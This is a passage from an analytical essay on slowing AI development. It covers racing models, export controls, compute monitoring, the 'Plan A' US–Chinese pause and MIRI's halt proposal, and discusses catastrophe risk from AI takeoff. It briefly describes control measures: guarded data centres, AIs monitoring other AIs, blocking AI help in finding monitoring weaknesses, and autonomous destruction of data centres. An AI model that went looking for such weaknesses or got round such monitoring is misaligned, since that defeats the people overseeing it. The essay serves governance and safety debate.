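Immediate publication also changes how much of the danger each company takes into account. When three companies work separately, each bears only a third of the danger that its own research causes. With a shared frontier, one company's extra research brings the finish closer and increases the danger, both by a third as much as if all three had added research. Because both effects shrink by the same proportion, each company weighs speed against danger as it would under a common rule, and average research falls to the same 0.06 percent of compute.

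Real releases fall well short of this. They usually arrive late, which gives the company that made the discovery a head start. With the contest sensitivity in Gan's baseline, a four-month head start improves a company's odds against an equal rival by 35 percent. Companies also keep some research private, which can give them an advantage too. Even an open-weight release is less than full publication, because the trained parameters don't reveal the data or all the methods that produced them.

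Gan's result on publication doesn't account for foreign rivals, who can also read published findings. If American companies shared everything while Chinese companies kept their best work private, the Americans might stop racing one another but help a rival that was still racing. Partial openness can even speed up takeoff, because companies that keep competing can build on one another's discoveries.

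### Slowing down while a rival keeps racing

When a leader slows down, its followers slow down too. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies developed weaker models, Chinese companies would have less to distil and worse algorithms to steal. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore say the important question is how far behind China would be if the United States slowed down, rather than how far behind it is now.

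In Gan's model, a leader can slow down and still stay ahead indefinitely if it keeps putting at least 0.86 percent of its compute into capability research, because it then advances at least as fast as the follower could alone. If three American companies put in only 0.06 percent, the share that suits them when they have no foreign rival, a follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

A country can keep its lead and still make the world more dangerous. Gan simulates several rules for the leader, with a follower that is six months behind, races at full speed, and learns about safety half as fast.

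| What the leader does | Chance of a catastrophe anywhere (percent) | Part that comes from the follower (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80 | 13 |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29 | 10 |
| Uses 5 percent of compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety | 41 | 31 |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses all compute for customers | 71 | 18 |
| Does AI research only with older models | 87 | 36 |
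| Slows down to stay under a monthly risk cap | 97 | 47 |

The last two rules make the leader's own models safer. With no foreign rival, they would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 68 and 65 percent. But they slow the leader mainly towards the end of takeoff, which gives the follower time to catch up and build very capable models of its own. Both countries then have dangerous AI for months, and the follower knows less about how to control it.

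This weakens the argument for waiting until late in takeoff to slow down. The extra months with very capable systems are valuable if everyone uses them for safety, but less so if a rival uses them to catch up. Pausing for a year at the start works much better in these simulations, as it did in Gan's simulations, which had no foreign rival.

The table's results depend heavily on the assumption that all danger ends when the first country finishes takeoff, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone from the other country's. If the follower's models stay dangerous until that country finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is between 86 and 99 percent under every policy in the table. The table also fixes the follower's behaviour in advance, but the AI Futures Project thinks China might slow down if the United States did, because China also wants AI development to be safe.

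Poor security is another reason to slow down early. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep a determined government out. If they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. Slowing down could give them a larger lead at that stage than racing would, but only if they improve their security in the meantime.

### Export controls as a way to buy time

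In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Such controls could make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up, giving American companies more room to slow down.

Projections by the Institute for Progress, cited by Astral Codex Ten, suggest that without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if Nvidia could also sell China its advanced chips, about twice as much. Astral Codex Ten estimates that having ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years.

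The measured lag is shorter than that. R1 and Kimi K3 came out years after the first controls, and most estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind. This could mean that compute matters less than supporters of controls think, or that followers get so much from the leader that a chip shortage does them limited harm. But Chinese companies trained many of their models on American chips they had stockpiled or smuggled, so the evidence doesn't show what well-enforced controls would do. Nobody knows how small the lag would have been without controls.

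Critics also argue that scarcity teaches Chinese companies to use compute more efficiently. Epoch AI describes efficiency as an important advantage for companies with little compute. Astral Codex Ten replies that researchers in both countries already work as hard as they can on efficiency, and that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones. Another objection is that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American suppliers. Astral Codex Ten thinks China would buy the chips and develop its own anyway, as it has done with other technologies. That seems likely because the Chinese government treats self-reliance as a goal in itself, though a complete cutoff could still make developing its own chips more urgent.

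Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much time different measures would buy.

| Change to the follower | Time to catch a halted leader (months) | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses as long as it can (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 29 |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 24 |
| Own research is 25 percent slower | 13.5 | 24 |
| Diffusion from the leader is halved | 14.9 | 18 |

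Halving diffusion helps most, which is a reason for better security and limits on distillation. But this result depends partly on the assumption that the follower gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. If the true share is lower, chip controls are more valuable. Chip controls also prevent a larger loss of lead time, because if chip sales gave China half as much compute as the United States, it could catch a halted leader in at most six months, compared with 8.6 months if it had a tenth as much.

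Export controls slow takeoff only if American companies or their government use the added lead over China to slow down. Otherwise, the controls could make American takeoff slightly faster, because a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China may go to an American data centre instead.

They would also need better enforcement. According to Astral Codex Ten, the agency responsible for stopping chip smuggling had a budget of about $50 million a year, which experts consider too little. Some AI safety advocates want chips to carry tags that let governments track their location and use. The tags would make smuggling harder, and inspectors could later use them to check whether a country was keeping an agreement to slow down.

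## The Plan A proposal for a US–Chinese slowdown

The most detailed proposal for a joint US–Chinese slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and both countries stop there for five years. They resume development in 2040, and superintelligence soon follows. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

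Under Plan A, AI keeps improving for most of the time before 2035. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. Takeoff lasts roughly five years, measured from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. The long pause comes after takeoff, when billions of expert-level AIs work on making superintelligence safe. People keep these AIs in guarded data centres and have other companies' AIs watch them. If nobody has solved the problem by 2040, the pause can continue.

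Alexander thinks stretching the slowdown over fifty years would be dangerous, because agreements between rivals tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once somebody can train dangerous AI on a university's computers, neither country can be sure what the other is doing.

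### How the countries would check on each other

The agreement starts with each country declaring its compute. The whole world then pauses training of new models, probably by limiting chips to running existing ones, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Training resumes after long negotiations over permanent rules.

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could control where new chips go. They would find most existing chips in data centres too large to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. The chips would then go to licensed data centres where the other country's inspectors could install monitoring devices. Alexander says the devices would take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the initial hardware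 cost at less than $10 billion and the continuing cost at 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre.

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The progress equation gives a similar answer. Suppose a country starts with as much compute as the leading company, hides 1.5 percent of it at the Automated Coder milestone, and uses all the hidden compute for research. The leading company would have used 50 percent of its compute for research. If the hidden compute never grows, the project's takeoff lasts 31.7 × √(50/1.5) months, or about 15 years.

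A hidden project could finish sooner by using research that everyone else publishes. Plan A is meant to limit this by getting most of its progress from larger training runs, which a small project can't copy. The people who worked on the scenario had different intuitions about hidden projects, and *Additional research for Plan A* describes their uncertainty as substantial.

Plan A also requires *total research transparency*. Companies would publish what they do in their research data centres, including how they design and train models and try to make them safe. Customers' use of the models would stay private. Publication would let outsiders look for dangerous practices or hidden loyalties, and let other companies and countries catch up. As in Gan's racing model, prompt publication would also give companies less reason to race.

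### What happens to takeoff if a pause collapses

If chip factories kept working, a compute overhang would build up during a pause, and both countries would already know how to use it.

Suppose they pause at the Automated Coder, compute keeps doubling every six months, and the agreement collapses after *d* months. Research capacity doubles with each year of the pause, so with the calibration Gan uses, the takeoff that follows lasts

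$$T(d) = 12\,\log_2\big(1 + 1.83 \times 2^{-d/12}\big) \text{ months}$$

The first column of results in the table uses this formula. The other columns assume that compute is limited during the pause and can double every six months afterward.

| Length of the pause | Compute doubles every six months (months of takeoff) | Compute doubles every twelve months (months of takeoff) | No new compute is left when the pause ends (months of takeoff) |
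|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| One year | 11.2 | 14.4 | 18 |
| Two years | 6.5 | 11.2 | 18 |
| Five years | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18 |

A five-year pause with unlimited construction of compute gives the world much longer to prepare, but the whole takeoff then lasts a month. Halving the growth rate of compute during the pause makes takeoff much longer than that, though still shorter than 18 months. To keep takeoff at 18 months, the countries must either build no compute during the pause or get rid of what they built.

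Plan A's overhang could be even larger. Tom Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that basis, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and perhaps a day if it collapsed in 2040.

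Gan's equation is less sensitive to compute. A hundred times as much compute shortens an 18-month takeoff to about three months, and ten thousand times as much shortens it to about ten days. By 2040 takeoff would already have ended, and the equation doesn't cover the next step, from expert-level AI to superintelligence.

The shortest of these figures are hard to believe. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that if an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips won't produce it sooner. To fit a year's progress into a day, researchers would have to find a way around almost every such delay immediately. But even a takeoff of two or three months would leave governments very little time to respond.

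### Destroying the new compute

The AI Futures Project proposes making the buildout reversible. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. If either country broke the agreement, the other could destroy its data centres without killing anyone. Chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. The project calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*.

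Each country would store as many chips as it had before the deal, safe from its rival. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute by 2040 and China has 20 percent. If both lost their exposed data centres, the stored chips would return the United States to its earlier share of 80 percent and China to 8 percent. The race could then restart at roughly the speed it would have had in 2030, except that everybody would know the algorithms published since.

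Plan A therefore takes into account how it would affect a later takeoff, which many calls for a pause do not. Davidson doubts that the remedy would work.

If takeoff lasts weeks, inspectors who need several days to confirm a violation may be too late. A country planning to cheat could sabotage the monitoring first, then copy its new models out of the data centres before the other side destroyed them. It might also disable the shutdown mechanism on its chips and send troops to defend the buildings. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces far from its own data centres, and stopping AI models everywhere from helping anyone search for weaknesses in the monitoring.

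Deterrence also becomes harder with more than two powers. If Europe could run its own intelligence explosion, the United States might be able to destroy only some of Europe's data centres and have to depend on China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could then cheat together.

Davidson worries most that the country that had kept its word wouldn't carry out its threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. Nuclear deterrence relies on the fear of retaliation, but here that fear would discourage a country from enforcing the agreement, since it would lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, or the cheater could rebuild quickly. By the mid-2030s these would make up most of the physical economy. A government would have to be very sure that a fast takeoff was worse than that destruction, and a new president might not be.

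Davidson suggests a possible fix in which highly reliable AI systems would destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but both countries could then lose most of their economies to a false alarm. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman already sees a danger in making valuable data centres easy to destroy, because a government that expects to lose its own might strike first or try to seize its rival's.

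Davidson leans towards the alternative, which is to stop building compute and let software improve slowly. Less compute would pile up, so both sides would have less to gain from cheating. But with less compute, developers may need more efficient models whose reasoning people can't read, instead of large models that reason in readable text. Better software would also leak to hidden projects more easily than chips would. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but argues for starting with software because a government can add data centres later much more easily than it can destroy them.

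How much the overhang matters also depends on what would happen without Plan A. If a race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race can hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, a failed Plan A could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

Davidson raised this problem with the AI Futures Project in comments on a draft. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this problem is why the plan provides for destroying new compute, but Davidson doubts that anyone would destroy it.

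### How long both countries would want to comply

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan tests whether a pause like Plan A's could last without relying on goodwill. Both countries pause at the start of takeoff, with one six months behind the other. Each then decides whether to comply or to advance in secret.

In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the two end up racing. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts its research and they race. With a probability *p* of catching the cheater, complying is at least as good as cheating if

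$$2.5 \ge 1.0\,p + 3.2\,(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge 0.32$$

A chance of about one in three of getting caught is enough to deter cheating, because a country loses 1.5 if it is caught and gains only 0.7 if it succeeds. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

Inspectors have to catch a cheating follower before it overtakes the leader's frozen model. The follower's catch-up time starts at 12 months, but it shrinks as compute grows, even though the capability gap stays the same. A secret project that begins a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that begins after two years would take 5.7 months.

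Inspectors with less time must work harder to keep the same chance of success, which makes monitoring more expensive. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive at month 18.9, when the follower becomes able to catch up in less than 6.9 months.

The table shows how this date changes. The last three rows use Gan's equations with slower compute growth and the other values unchanged. These rows are for a pause long enough for cheating to succeed.

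| What changes from the example | Last month in which both countries would comply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9 |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The countries are equally capable, and a lead of twelve months' progress is decisive | 12.4 |
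| Compute doubles every twelve months | About 42 |
| Compute doubles every eighteen months | About 65 |
| Equally capable countries, and compute doubles every eighteen months | About 31 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes complying safer and therefore more valuable. The 31.8 months with cheaper monitoring partly reflect the example's three-year pause, because after 31.8 months, research would resume on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

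Plan A's 60-month pause fails this test by a wide margin if compute doubles every six months, even with matched safety research or monitoring at half the cost. But in the scenario, compute doubles only every one to three years from 2034 to 2040. If it doubled every eighteen months, the pause could last the full 60 months.

However, the plan's measures to publish research and share out compute would bring China close to the US in AI capability, and Gan finds that countries have less time to respond to cheating when their capabilities are more similar. If they were equally capable, slower compute growth would support only about half of the planned pause. So although transparency makes companies less eager to race, it could make it harder for countries to rely on each other.

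Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and no evidence supports the values, so these dates aren't forecasts. If the monitoring devices are as cheap as the AI Futures Project expects, both countries might be willing to pay for much more monitoring. Gan also assumes that inspectors never report a false violation and that a country loses its strategic position if it is overtaken, even briefly. But in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated and overtook the leader would still finish takeoff second, because the leader has much more compute. A government that cared only about finishing first would therefore have less reason to cheat.

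The payoffs also assume that racing is only moderately dangerous. If a race carried the 80 percent chance of catastrophe from Gan's simulation, the leader would at first rather let a cheater go ahead than restart its own research, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Six months of safety research would lower the risk enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation would then last only until month 10.4. This is close to Davidson's worry, since a country that fears a race more will want an agreement more but may be less willing to do what the agreement requires when the other side cheats.

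### An agreement that stops the research itself

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter agreement, also led by the United States and China. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of common estimates of GPT-4's training compute, and require supervision of training runs above 10²² operations. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would need about five years to reach the upper limit, so a smaller group of chips couldn't easily exceed it in secret.

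The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Without this ban, a fixed limit on compute would weaken every year. If better algorithms make compute three times as effective each year, the rate Aschenbrenner used, then after five years a developer could do as much within the limit as 243 times the compute would have allowed at the start. Plan A would instead have researchers publish their new algorithms, although an international consortium could forbid companies from using the dangerous ones.

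Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run by letting it reason for longer or by training its successor on the answers. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* examines both methods and finds that longer reasoning weakens the limits but doesn't completely break them.

MIRI's agreement has no restart date and would last until people could develop superintelligence safely. MIRI accepts that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the halt would be costly for industry and financial markets. If the agreement collapsed, the next takeoff would start from less advanced software than under Plan A. It could still be fast, unless the countries had limited chip production as well as chip use.

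Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that people and AIs working together on safety would probably settle on wrong answers, and that governments wouldn't want to hear that they should stop AI development. But he said on the blog thezvi that Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade them to shut it down.

The AI Futures Project lists a shutdown among the alternatives to Plan A and says it might even be better. Its main objection is that a shutdown would be unstable. Kokotajlo adds that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter little in a world full of monitored AI, but could give its owner a large advantage in a world that had dismantled its chip industry.

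A critic in the discussion of the plan wants to ban researchers from sharing new ideas, because one efficient algorithm could let someone build superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that a ban would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to it if governments were willing. Another commenter asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials both learned such an algorithm in secret. Each government could run it without the other knowing, so secrecy might leave the algorithm only with the two governments that have the strongest reasons to use it.

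### Politics, freedom and lost benefits

Even the plan's authors think governments probably won't adopt it. Friedman objects that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places to put data centres instead of as countries with their own interests. Canadian voters may not want to host thousands of Chinese data centres that everyone expects the United States to bomb in a crisis.

The two main governments might also want incompatible things, since the terms that attract China are the ones an American president would find hardest to defend. Alexander argues that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. But some critics quoted on thezvi think America would insist on staying ahead, which China would refuse. Davidson, who broadly supports Plan A, worries that if the deal failed and nobody destroyed the new compute, China would be much more likely to win the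 race that followed.

Kokotajlo now favours a different order, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. An early rule could require companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers. Kokotajlo expects this to slow China too. Starting with domestic rules would spare the two countries from having to agree on everything at once, but China would have less reason to sign if it were already catching up.

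The technology writer Ramez Naam calls Plan A a recipe for authoritarianism. He argues that its controls on computing and research violate the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect Americans' speech and privacy. To limit this danger, the plan would keep customers' conversations private and let each country regulate its own companies. It is also meant to prevent a few companies or officials from controlling all the most capable AI. Even with these protections, the governments would know where nearly every advanced chip was and could shut most of them down. A future government could use those powers for purposes other than safety.

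Critics also fear losing the benefits of faster AI. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok objects to giving up property rights and handing power to new institutions without a clear understanding of the risks and how to solve them. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, replied that AI would advance quickly to the level of top experts and pause only while it was transforming the world. In the scenario, annual economic growth reaches about 85 percent by 2032–33, and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Patients would wait a few years longer for some cures than they would in a race, but far less time than they would expect today.

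This defence depends on superintelligence being close and on the scenario's economic forecasts, which even some sympathetic readers find too optimistic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the plan seriously, says it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments carry out Plan A, and defends the plan only as better than the alternatives.

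Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, isn't sure how close superintelligence is. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent. People who expect slow progress could accept this because they think the events won't happen. But AI companies are automating their own research before most other jobs, so takeoff could be nearly over before unemployment reached 25 percent. A trigger based on how much AI speeds up research would give governments more time.
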